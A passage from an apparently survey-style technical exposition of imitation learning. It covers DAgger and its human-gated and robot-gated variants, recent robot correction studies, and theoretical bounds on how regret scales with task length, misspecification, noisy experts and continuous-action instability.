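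Once training has run long enough for the regret to vanish, the guarantee is J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + Tε_class. Here ε_class is the extra cost per decision of the best available policy, and u no longer appears because the loss already includes the cost of each mistake. If the baseline is the expert's own choice, as in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018), ε_class can be negative, and the learned policy can outperform the expert. The same paper derives DAgger as a special case in which the cost is the difference between the learner's action and the expert's.

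This information is hard to collect. A 600-step rollout gives DAgger 600 labels but gives AggreVaTe only one example, and the car has to try the action, which is too dangerous near a real cliff. AggreVaTe also scores each action as if the expert will drive the rest of the way. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with a drop on either side and a longer, safe one. The expert can handle the narrow road, so turning into it scores well. If no policy in the class can stay on the narrow road, AggreVaTe may still choose it and fall, even though some policy in the class could have taken the safe road.

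### When the expert is a person

A planning program can label any state on request. People find this much harder, because they are used to seeing what their steering does. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes the problem for a small drone flying among trees. After the first round, the learned policy flew the drone while the system recorded the pilot's commands without carrying them out. Pilots could easily tell whether to go left or right, but without feedback they often commanded too sharp a turn. They also had to react to sudden moves they would never have made themselves.

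When β_i is between 0 and 1, DAgger shares control between the expert and the learned policy step by step. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that a driver whose commands only sometimes take effect perceives a delay in the steering and starts to overcorrect. In their method, human-gated DAgger, the driver watches the learned policy and takes over when they judge that the car has entered an unsafe region. The driver has sole control until the car is safe again, then hands control back. The method adds only the driver's actions during these takeovers to the training set.

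Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All three methods began with a clone trained on 10,000 labels. The policy from behavioural cloning collided once and left the road six times, DAgger's collided once and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The collision rates imply that the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre, and the researchers regard the result as a reason for further testing.

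Human gating gives up part of DAgger's theoretical basis, because the proof requires labels for all the states the learner reaches and the driver labels only those that follow a takeover. Small errors that the driver tolerates stay uncorrected, and the method is unsuitable where danger develops faster than a person can react. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) raises a broader doubt about labelling the robot's states. It compared this approach with ordinary demonstrations in a grid world and on a physical robot, and suggests that ordinary demonstrations may be preferable when the supervisor is a person and the model is flexible enough to fit them very closely.

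### Corrections on robots in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers have since adopted human takeovers widely, often under the name DAgger. The most direct test of their value compares corrections with an equal amount of new data from ordinary demonstrations. *I3L* (2026) did this for eight tasks in which a robot moves around and handles objects. A hundred extra demonstrations raised the average success rate by 32.7 percentage points, while a hundred corrected rollouts, collected over four rounds, raised it by 68.3. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also found that corrections helped more than the same number of demonstration episodes, in four tasks with many-jointed robot hands.

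These comparisons count recordings but leave out the time an operator spends waiting for a policy to fail. That burden can fall quickly. In *Recova* (2026), on a task of drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. The gains also don't come only from reducing compounding error. Corrections add examples of states reached by drift, but they also concentrate the data on the hardest stage of the task, which would help even if the robot had reached that stage without a mistake.

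*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave operators two rules for correcting the robot. The first was to move it back to a familiar position before completing the current sub-task, and the second was to end the episode once that sub-task was done. Backing a hanger away from a shirt takes less precision than getting it into the collar from an awkward angle, so a policy should need fewer examples to learn it. After backing away, the policy can try again. If each attempt independently has an even chance of success, the chance that three attempts all fail is one in eight.

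With five hours of data, the policy hung a shirt successfully in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75 per cent with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, so the tests on Hu and colleagues' own robot are better evidence. In those tests, RaC did as well as training on full demonstrations with at most half as much data. It also outperformed HG-DAgger. Policies from later rounds made more recovery moves and succeeded more often, but they had also trained on more data, so this pattern alone does not show that the recovery moves caused the improvement.

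Hu and colleagues end the rollout after a correction because later stages would otherwise start from states that the policy reached with the operator's help and may not reach alone. In their simulated assembly task, stopping gave better results than continuing. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) instead returns control to the policy in the same rollout, sometimes repeatedly, which avoids restarting a long household task after each failure.

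Researchers also disagree about what to do with the part of a rollout before the takeover. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the actions that led to the failure as expert actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, trains only on action sequences that come entirely from a person, partly to exclude the hesitation and jerks around the takeover. But in *Pixel-UMI* (2026), keeping the complete corrected rollouts worked better than keeping only the interventions. Average progress on two tasks, folding a box and hanging a jacket, rose from 7 per cent to 80 per cent after two rounds with complete rollouts, and to 70 per cent with interventions alone.

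Training on corrections can also make a policy worse. In *BEE* (2026), a policy's success rate fell from 90 to 63 per cent after training on an operator's corrections. A policy that succeeds this often leaves few mistakes to correct, and the operator's way of moving may have conflicted with what the policy had already learned. The result does not refute DAgger's theorem, because human takeovers meet few of its conditions and human corrections are not the same as labels from a consistent expert.

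### Asking before acting

An operator who watches for trouble may notice it too late. In robot-gated methods, the machine decides when to request help, commonly when several policies trained on the same data choose widely different actions. Kelly and colleagues set a warning threshold from the level of disagreement at the moments when drivers had intervened. In simulation, a car that started in a state above the threshold collided about 12 times as often as one that started below it, which is evidence that disagreement indicates risk. Choosing the threshold is difficult in general, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) notes that earlier methods needed tuning for each task or a preset rate of intervention.

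*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that can ask the expert for help, with guarantees for settings where the world never restarts and one mistake may be permanent. The imitator starts with a list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight for how plausibly it describes the expert. Whenever the expert acts, the imitator raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the action well. At each step, it considers only the leading candidates, which are those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all candidates ranked as high or higher. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the expert.

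Suppose two leading candidates remain. One steers left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the other steers left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The imitator steers left with probability 0.6, steers right with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with the remaining 0.3. As long as the true expert is among the leading candidates, the imitator is never more likely than the expert to choose any given action by itself, so it never chooses one that the expert would never take.

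If w is the expert's prior weight, the expert stays among the leading candidates for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The chance of asking, θ_t, tends to zero, because the expected sum of its cubes over all time is finite:

E[ Σ_t θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A further theorem limits the probability of any bad event in terms of its probability with the expert in charge, so events that are rare enough under the expert stay unlikely under the imitator.

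These limits are numerically extremely weak. With four actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the right-hand side is about 10^16, so the imitator could ask the expert at every step for longer than any real task lasts. With the same values and 600 steps, the limit on the probability of a bad event falls below 1 only if the expert's own chance of causing it is below about e^(−15,000,000). The theorems are valuable because they show that such an imitator is possible without restarts.

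In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than the limits suggest. It chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 candidate policies. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which contained a request. The imitator asked the expert 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any run.

In that simulation, the candidate list included the expert's true policy, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption, called realizability, will often be false for a real person. They think it plausible that a close approximation on the list would be enough, but they have not proved it. The designer must also set α well below an unknown prior weight, and the expert must be ready to act whenever the imitator queries them.

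## How the loss and the policy class change the dependence on task length

The T²ε bound assumes that the policy's per-step error, ε, is already known. But a designer usually has n demonstrations and wants to know how many more a longer task will need. That number depends on whether the policy uses the same rule at every step, which loss it is trained to minimise, and whether the policy class contains the expert's policy.

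### A separate rule for every step

Rajaraman and colleagues proved the quadratic lower bound in 2020 for learners that keep a separate table of actions for each step. Such a learner can learn the expert's action in state s at step t only if some demonstration passed through s at exactly that step. A 600-step demonstration therefore gives each of 600 tables one example.

Let p be the probability that the expert is in state s at step t. The probability that a new expert rollout is in s at that step and none of the n demonstrations was is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(en) for any p, where e is about 2.72. Summing over the |S| states gives an error of at most |S|/(en) at each step, and multiplying by T² gives the |S|T²/n bound for cloning.

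The lower bound has the same form because, over T steps, the chance of meeting a state that no demonstration covered at that step can reach about |S|T/n. The learner then has to guess, and in the hardest problems a wrong guess leaves it about T worse than the expert.

### One rule, tested on whole demonstrations

Most cloned policies do not work this way. A neural network that steers a car has the same weights at step 1 and step 600, so every step of a demonstration is evidence about a single rule. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed how much this matters. They assume a deterministic expert, a finite class Π of candidate policies that contains the expert's, and a total cost (or reward) between 0 and R for any rollout. A clone trained with logarithmic loss on n demonstrations then satisfies

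J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The left side is the clone's regret, its extra cost compared with the expert. T does not appear on the right. If each step costs up to 1, then R = T and the limit grows linearly with T. If the task only counts success or failure, R = 1 and the limit stays the same however long the task is.

The missing factor of T can be explained using ρ, the chance that the clone would disagree with the expert at least once during a whole expert rollout. The chance of disagreement per step averages ε, and these chances add up to Tε over the rollout, so ρ lies between ε and Tε. Both ends are possible. Suppose ε is 0.001 and T is 600. If one drive in 1,000 takes place in fog, and the clone gets every step wrong in fog and none wrong otherwise, ρ is 0.001. If the clone instead has an independent 0.001 chance of error at each step, ρ is 0.45.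 Ross and Bagnell's proof uses only ε, so it must use the upper bound, Tε, for ρ.

Demonstrations give direct evidence about ρ. Suppose a learner discards every candidate policy that disagrees with the expert anywhere in the n demonstrations. A candidate survives with probability (1 − ρ)^n, which is at most e^(−nρ). With 20 demonstrations, a candidate with ρ at 45 per cent has about six chances in a million of surviving, while the one that fails only in fog has a 98 per cent chance. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving candidate has ρ at most log(|Π|/δ)/n. A rollout with a disagreement does at most R worse than the expert's, so the regret is then at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n. The older analysis used the demonstrations to bound ε by log(|Π|/δ)/n and then multiplied by T to allow for the worst possible ρ, but this factor is unnecessary because the demonstrations already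 bound ρ by the same value.

This argument uses 0-1 error, and Foster and colleagues confirm that 0-1 error works as well as logarithmic loss when every candidate policy is deterministic and training reaches zero error. Logarithmic loss extends the result to policies that output probabilities. Its sum over a demonstration is −log q, where q is the probability that the policy would choose all T of the expert's actions. Because 1 − q is at most −log q, the expected loss per demonstration is at least ρ. A policy with a small total loss must therefore match most expert rollouts from beginning to end.

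Foster and colleagues also find that logarithmic loss is less sensitive to imperfect training. If training stops short of the minimum by ε_opt, the regret can grow by about RTε_opt with 0-1 error but by only about Rε_opt with logarithmic loss. Much of this difference comes from the units, however, because they average 0-1 error over the steps but sum logarithmic loss over the whole demonstration. An excess logarithmic loss of ε_opt at every step would restore the factor of T.

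### Exchanging the learner's states for the expert's

The full proof treats minimising logarithmic loss as maximum likelihood estimation, with each demonstration as one observation. Standard results then bound the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the clone's and the expert's rollouts. This squared distance is the sum of (√p − √p′)² over all possible rollouts, where p and p′ are a rollout's probabilities under the two policies. If the expert is deterministic, the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the clone's own rollouts is at most four times this sum. The cost comparison uses the chance of a disagreement in the expert's rollouts, so the proof has to relate disagreement on the clone's states to disagreement on the expert's.

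It can do so at no cost. Run π, and in each state also draw an action from π_E without carrying it out. The probability that the two agree at every step is

Σ P(s_1) Π_t π(a_t | s_t) π_E(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of states and actions, and Π_t means a product over the steps. Swapping π and π_E leaves the expression unchanged. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever policy is in control.

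A learned policy's per-step error can differ between the expert's states and its own. In Ross and Bagnell's three-state problem with task length T, the learned policy's error rate was ε on the expert's states and εT on its own, although its chance of disagreeing with the expert at least once was εT on both.

The argument holds even if the clone never recovers from a mistake. A single mistake may still ruin the rest of the rollout, and the regret is small only because few rollouts contain one.

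The number of policies in the class now determines how the limit depends on T. With a separate rule for each step, |Π| is the product of the numbers of rules available at each of the T steps, so log|Π| = T log|Π_1|, where |Π_1| is the number for one step.

| Total cost of a rollout | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| R stays fixed as T grows | R log\|Π\|/n (no dependence on T) | RT log\|Π_1\|/n (linear) |
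| Up to 1 per step, so R = T | T log\|Π\|/n (linear) | T² log\|Π_1\|/n (quadratic) |

The bottom right entry agrees with the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. In a 600-step task with 50 states, two actions and a cost of up to 1 per step, the formula with δ = 0.01 requires about 32,000 demonstrations to guarantee a regret of at most 6 if the policy uses the same table at every step. It requires about 16.6 million if the policy uses a separate table for each step.

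These numbers are useful only for comparison. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, log|Π| is about 11 million, and the limit would be meaningless until the designer had collected nearly 90 million demonstrations. Foster and colleagues extend the analysis to infinite classes with finer measures of complexity, but the analysis is mainly useful for showing how the number of demonstrations needed changes with T.

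### Why interaction cannot always help

Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound for learners that can query the expert. For any T and n, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times T/n. Mistakes in this problem are easy to repair (its recoverability is 1).

For example, suppose one drive in n, on average, is foggy from start to finish, the two candidates differ only in fog, and each wrong action there adds 1 to the loss but has no later effect. The learner has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no fog in n drives. If it sees none, it has to guess, and half the time it will pick the wrong candidate and incur a loss of T on every foggy drive. The expected regret is therefore about 0.18T/n. The learner cannot cause fog by steering differently, so it gains nothing from having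 the expert label its own drives.

Interaction can still help with particular policy classes. For a version of DAgger with logarithmic loss, Foster and colleagues obtained a regret of about u Σ_t log|Π_t|/n, where u is the recoverability and Π_t is the set of rules available at step t. With separate rules for each step, this replaces R in the cloning limit with u, so a task in which mistakes are easy to correct needs far fewer labelled rollouts. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, had found such a gap for tables of actions, with uT in place of T². With one shared rule, the DAgger limit becomes uT log|Π|/n, which is better than cloning's R log|Π|/n only if u is below R/T, or below 1 when each step costs up to 1.

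A learner can sometimes do much better by exploring. Foster and colleagues added a state to their hard problem in which the expert's action reveals which of the two candidate policies is the expert's. The expert never visits this state, so no demonstration includes it, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner there. An algorithm that deliberately visits the state identifies the expert's policy in a few episodes, however rare the situation in which the two candidates differ.

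### Experts who vary their actions

A single disagreement no longer rules out a candidate if the expert acts at random. Telling a coin that lands heads half the time from one that does so 51 per cent of the time takes thousands of tosses, and the number quadruples each time the difference halves. The limit for cloning a random expert is correspondingly weaker. Leaving out constants and a logarithm of n, Foster and colleagues show that the regret is at most

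√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log(|Π|/δ)/n

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. It is the sum, over the steps of the rollout, of the squared difference between the expected result of the chosen action and the expert's average over all its actions in that state. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds R².

If R = T and σ² takes its largest value, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed regret grows with T², even with one shared rule. A matching lower bound also holds for interactive methods. If no single action changes the expected total by more than a fixed amount, up or down, both σ² and the number of demonstrations grow only in proportion to T.

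This seems to conflict with Rajaraman and colleagues' result that, in problems with finitely many states, random experts were only slightly harder to copy than fixed ones. But their guarantee is for regret averaged over possible data sets, and on average, copying the expert's recorded frequencies helps about as much as it hurts. Foster and colleagues show that no method can guarantee the faster rate for an individual data set, even with constant probability.

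### Experiments with longer tasks

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues cloned neural-network experts on tasks of different lengths. The clones had the same architecture as the experts, so the realizability assumption was safe. They rescaled rewards to keep R constant, so the older bound on regret grew in proportion to T, while the new one stayed constant.

Foster and colleagues varied the task length T from 50 to 500 in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Regret was roughly the same at all lengths in Walker2d and fell slightly with length in BeamRider. They suggest that longer demonstrations helped because each contains more examples of the same rule.

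The other two tasks fitted less well. In a driving game on a grid, regret rose slightly with T. In the language task, a small transformer had to complete a string of brackets so that every open bracket was closed in the right order. Regret there clearly rose with the number of symbols to be added. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself becoming harder, since a longer string can have more brackets open at once. They support this by showing that the expert network's weights grew with T, much more for brackets than for driving. The explanation is plausible, but weight size is an indirect measure of log|Π|, and a theory that allows log|Π| to grow with T can accommodate almost any rise in regret.

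The results are better evidence for a weak dependence on T than for logarithmic loss as its cause. Clones trained on squared error did about as well in Walker2d and the driving game. Logarithmic loss did have a practical advantage in Walker2d, where its value on held-out demonstrations tracked the reward closely during training, while policies with nearly the same squared error could earn quite different rewards. Neither loss has a general guarantee when actions are continuous, as they are in Walker2d. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) extends the analysis to actions sorted into discrete bins, but only with stable dynamics and smooth policies.

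### When no candidate matches the expert

Realizability is a strong assumption outside such experiments. A small network may be unable to represent the expert's rule, or the learner may lack some of the expert's information. The learner and the expert may also have different actions available, as *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out.

When the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, training with logarithmic loss can select the worse of the available policies. Suppose the class contains only two policies for the 600-step drive. Policy A matches the expert perfectly except in fog, which affects one drive in 1,000, where it gives the expert's action a probability of one in a million at every step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at every step of every drive. The average loss per drive is 8.3 for A and 6.0 for B, so training selects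 B. Yet A matches the expert throughout 99.9 per cent of drives, and B in only 0.24 per cent. A has the higher average loss because logarithmic loss heavily penalises its confident errors in fog. Minimising per-step 0-1 error would have selected A.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, worked out how large this effect can be by comparing the clone's squared Hellinger distance from the expert with that of the best policy in the class. With logarithmic loss and unlimited data, the clone's squared distance can be larger by a factor of about T log W, where W is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the expert and a candidate policy give to the same action. In the example, W is a million. If a candidate policy can give an action zero probability, the factor has no upper limit.

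If the expert is a program whose probabilities the designer can read, mixing a little of the expert's policy into each candidate during training removes the dependence on W. The factor of T remains, and Rohatgi and colleagues proved that it affects every method that trains by summing a separate loss for each step. The proof also covers forward training, so querying the expert does not automatically avoid the problem. Their worst case, however, depends on the best policy differing from the expert by only 2^(−T).

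Rohatgi and colleagues show that an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator (unrelated to the ρ above), reduces the factor to a constant using only the demonstrations, without interaction. It compares candidates in pairs by how probable each makes a whole demonstration. It also limits the influence of any one demonstration, so the foggy drives in the example could no longer outweigh all the others. But the search over pairs is impractical for large classes. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for a simple family of sequence models can avoid a factor that grows substantially with T.

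### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed to clone a deterministic expert need not grow with T² if the learner uses the same rule at every step and that rule can represent the expert. This removes one general argument for interaction. Later work in favour of interaction changes one of the theorem's conditions without contradicting it.

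One such condition is that the learner can represent everything the expert does. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows an extremely complicated random rule, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with only demonstrations has to learn the rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction in a few episodes.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general algorithm, OVI. It requires a class of functions that contains the expert's value function, which is the expected total reward after each action if the expert then takes over. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For instance, if two routes are equally good, the learner can ignore the expert's reasons for choosing between them.

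OVI trains one step at a time on the learner's own states, as forward training does. At each step, it searches for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every value function in the class. Viano and colleagues prove that no method can do this from demonstrations alone. Without further assumptions, the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class.

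They also tested OVI on simulated control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide. Cloning received ten expert trajectories, and the interactive methods received ten rounds of expert labels. OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The proven upper bound on the number of expert queries it needs grows at least as fast as T⁵, so the experiments are better evidence of its practical value than the theorem.

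Another condition is that the demonstrations come from the expert the learner is meant to match. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that takes a random action with probability η at each step, and they judge the learner against the same expert without the noise. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^(−(T+2)). For T = 600, that factor is about 420 when η is one per cent and about 26 trillion when it is five per cent. Each random action can take the expert off its intended path, so few demonstrations show what it would do late in a rollout without noise. In interactive learning, the learner's policy chooses the actions and the expert only labels them, so a random answer spoils one label but does not change the learner's state. The number of rounds then grows no faster than T².

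Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest. With η at 20 per cent, cloning had learned nothing after more than a million expert interactions, while their interactive method reached perfect accuracy. The test was especially hard for cloning because every symbol after the expert's first error in a demonstration was random.

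### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

Foster and colleagues count labelled trajectories, so an interactive learner pays for 600 labels on every 600-step rollout, even if one would do. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels. Their version of DAgger, called STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the rollout, asks the expert for the action there and updates the policy at once. For a deterministic expert in the class, N labels give a regret of about

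uT log|Π|/N

When DAgger uses one policy for all time steps, its bound has the same form as STAGGER's, but with the number of fully labelled rollouts in place of N. STAGGER therefore gets the same guarantee with one label per rollout as DAgger gets with T labels per rollout.

For cloning, N labels make up N/T demonstrations and give a regret of about RT log|Π|/N. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded one, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. On the 600-step drive with R = 600 and u = 5, the two methods break even when an interactive label costs about 120 times as much as a recorded one, ignoring constants. On the cliff road, where u is also 600, STAGGER has no advantage at any price. The same is true on a task scored only by success or failure if one wrong action can turn success into failure.

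Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps each. On several of them, STAGGER used half as many labels as cloning and did at least as well, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. They counted labels but not rollouts, which is reasonable in a simulator. On a real car, STAGGER would need a new drive for almost every label, and the drives could easily cost more than the labels.

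Starting with demonstrations can avoid some of the worst rollouts. In another of Li and Zhang's examples, the expert usually travels along a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never enters. A clone learns the cliff edge from the demonstrations, but it can get stuck in the rest area until the episode ends. STAGGER starts without having learned the edge, so it falls early in most rollouts and learns slowly about the states further along. A hybrid that learns the edge from demonstrations needs only a few expert labels to learn how to leave the rest area.

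Li and Zhang also tried the hybrid on the four control tasks, counting each interactive label as two recorded ones against the labelling budget. They devoted an eighth, a quarter or a half of the budget to demonstrations. With a suitable share, the hybrid outperformed both cloning and STAGGER, but a designer would not know beforehand which share to choose.

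## Exponential growth when actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues' guarantee, like Ross and Bagnell's, depends on how often the clone's actions exactly match the expert's. Exact matches almost never happen when an action, such as a steering angle, can take any value. The analysis must instead use the distance between the clone's action and the expert's, and in some systems the effect of a small distance grows exponentially with the length of the task.

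Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate the difficulty using a very easy learning problem. The expert's action is an unknown function of one number, z, between 0 and 1, and never changes faster than z does. A learner that sees n exact examples can get within about 1/n of the right action. But the function can take many paths between examples, so the learner cannot determine its exact value there, and in the worst case the learner's expected 0-1 error is 1 however large n is.

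### An example with one number

Suppose the state x is a distance from the intended path, and each step changes it to

x′ = 1.2x + u

where u is the action. Without any action, the distance grows by 20 per cent a step. The expert chooses u = −0.5x, which leaves x′ = 0.7x, so the distance soon vanishes. The learner has the right idea but corrects too weakly, with u = −0.1x, which leaves x′ = 1.1x.

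If a demonstration starts at x = 0.01, the learner's action differs from the expert's by 0.004 at the first step, 0.0028 at the second and less at each later one. These differences add up to 0.004/(1 − 0.7), or about 0.013, and a longer demonstration adds almost nothing. But when the learner is in control, the distance is 0.026 after 10 steps, 1.2 after 50 and 138 after 100.

| Learner's rule | Summed action error on the expert's path | Factor by which x changes each step | x after 100 steps |
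|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.1x | 0.013 | 1.1 | 138 |
| u = −0.3x | 0.007 | 0.9 | 0.0000003 |
| u = −0.9x | 0.013 | 0.3 | practically 0 |

The rules −0.1x and −0.9x have the same error on the expert's states, but −0.1x fails while −0.9x returns to the path faster than the expert. Training error measures the size of the mistake in the coefficient, but the outcome also depends on the direction of the mistake.

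More precise training gives little protection against this kind of growth. If x = 1 counts as failure, the weak rule fails after about 48 steps when the starting distance is 0.01. Halving that distance delays the failure by only seven steps.

### When small errors fade

Control theorists have a name for systems in which small errors fade. A system has incremental stability, in the exponential form that Simchowitz and colleagues use, if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

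‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_{k=1}^{t} Cρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − u′_k‖

The effect of any difference between starting states or between actions shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step, up to the constant C. An action that is off by e at one step therefore shifts the later states by at most Ce/(1 − ρ) in total.

The definition can apply to a system alone or to a system controlled by a policy. In the second case, u and u′ are disturbances added to the policy's actions. The one-number system is unstable alone because of the factor 1.2. It is stable when the expert controls it, with ρ = 0.7 and C = 1, and unstable when the learner whose rule is −0.1x controls it.

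If the system is stable with the learner in control, the learner's errors cannot compound. Simchowitz and colleagues show that

J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ [C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)] × (summed action error on the expert's states)

where L limits how fast the learner's action changes with the state, and the cost of a step changes no faster than the state and action do. The sum may grow in proportion to T, but the factor in front of it does not depend on T.

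The proof reverses the series of drives used for the recoverability bound, so the expert steers first and the learner takes over one step later in each successive drive. Neighbouring drives differ in a single action, taken in a state on the expert's path, and the learner's stable control makes the effect of that difference fade. For the rule u = −0.3x, the factor is 2.3/0.1 = 23, so the extra cost is at most about 0.15, however long the task is.

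But the designer can't check from the recordings whether the system will be stable with the learner in control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it can be unstable even when the system is stable both alone and with the expert in control, and the learner copies the expert closely.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

Their proof uses a pair of systems, each with a state of two numbers, p and q, and an action of two numbers, u_p and u_q. With one of the parameter values they use, System A is

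p′ = 1.25p + 0.375q + u_p
q′ = −0.375p + 0.5q + u_q

and System B is

p′ = −0.9375p + 0.375q + u_p
q′ = 0.5q + u_q

Both systems are stable when every action is zero. In System A, p would grow on its own, but a positive p makes q negative, which then reduces p.

The expert in System A chooses u_p = −1.25p − 0.375q and u_q = 0.375p. The expert in System B chooses u_p = 0.9375p − 0.375q and u_q = 0. Both experts produce p′ = 0 and q′ = 0.5q, which is very stable.

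Suppose p is zero in every demonstration near the origin. Both experts then choose u_p = −0.375q and u_q = 0, and both systems respond identically, so the learner cannot tell which system it is in, however much of this data it has.

A smooth policy that has learned the right response to q has the approximate form u_p = ap − 0.375q close to the origin, where the data leave a undetermined. This cancels the influence of q on p, so p becomes (1.25 + a)p in System A and (−0.9375 + a)p in System B:

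| Learner's a | Factor on p in System A | Factor on p in System B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (System A's expert) | 0 | −2.19 |
| −0.156 | 1.09 | −1.09 |
| 0 | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| 0.9375 (System B's expert) | 2.19 | 0 |

The two factors differ by 2.19 for every value of a, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, and p grows exponentially in at least one of the systems. Taking no action would have kept both systems stable. By correctly copying the expert's response to q, the learner removes the effect that kept System A stable, and it lacks the information needed to replace that effect.

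To make p differ from zero, the full construction starts half the rollouts in a separate region, where the expert's first action cancels a complicated function of the state and brings p to exactly 0. The learner can only estimate that function from its examples, so its first action leaves p slightly off zero, and its later actions multiply the error.

A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this exponential growth by discarding every policy that would make the system unstable, although the search might take too much computation to be practical. In the one-number example, knowing the factor 1.2 is enough to rule out any coefficient weaker than −0.2. The problem is difficult because the learner has to infer both the policy and the system from recordings of an expert who never needed to correct p.

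### How large the errors become

Let ε_n be the training error, meaning the action error on the expert's states, that a good learner achieves with n demonstrations. For every method that returns a simple policy, Simchowitz and colleagues show that some system in their family gives a regret of at least about

min{ 1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²) }

A simple policy, in their sense, chooses its action from the current state alone. Its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. L limits how fast the average action changes with the state, and M, which is the cap, limits how fast that rate of change can vary. A learner could avoid the instability by departing from the expert on the demonstrated states, but that would itself cause an error about the size of the cap.

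If the constants and the cap were all 1, a training error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 190 steps, or 19 seconds at ten decisions a second. Halving the training error would add about 14 steps. Large errors also occur with at least a fixed probability, so the high average error is not just the result of a few rare failures.

The bound applies to every way of training a simple policy from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning with full knowledge of the costs. Changing the loss function therefore does not avoid the bound unless it leads to a different kind of policy.

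A stronger result holds if the system is stable under the expert's control but may be unstable on its own. For every learner, including those whose policies are random, abrupt or dependent on the past, the regret can be of order 2^T times the training error. After 30 steps, 2^T is about a billion. The proof needs a state with many dimensions, 43 for T = 100, but the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of T.

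### Policies that escape

The bound for stable systems fails if the policy breaks any one of the conditions for being simple. Simchowitz and colleagues explain why with a one-dimensional system, x′ = ±ρx + u, where ρ is known and greater than 1 but the sign is not. (This ρ measures growth, unlike the one in the definition of stability.) A smooth fixed rule u = kx fails for one of the two signs, for the same reason as before. There are several ways round this:

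- A policy that depends on time can use −ρx at one step and +ρx at the next. One of them cancels x exactly, and x then stays at zero.
- A policy with memory can work out the sign from how the state responded to its last action, and cancel x from then on.
- A policy that picks −ρx or +ρx at random has an even chance of reaching zero at each step. If it picks wrongly, x grows by a factor of 2ρ, but the chance that this happens ten times in a row is less than one in a thousand.
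- A policy that changes abruptly can switch between the two rules as x passes through successive bands of distance from zero, so that x soon lands in a band where the rule is right.

With ρ = 1.2 and a starting error of 0.01, the expected error of the random policy never exceeds about 0.025, if any error above 1 counts as 1. Some exponential growth remains, but only in increasingly rare rollouts. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a correspondingly weaker lower bound for a broad class of smooth policies whose randomness may depend on the state.

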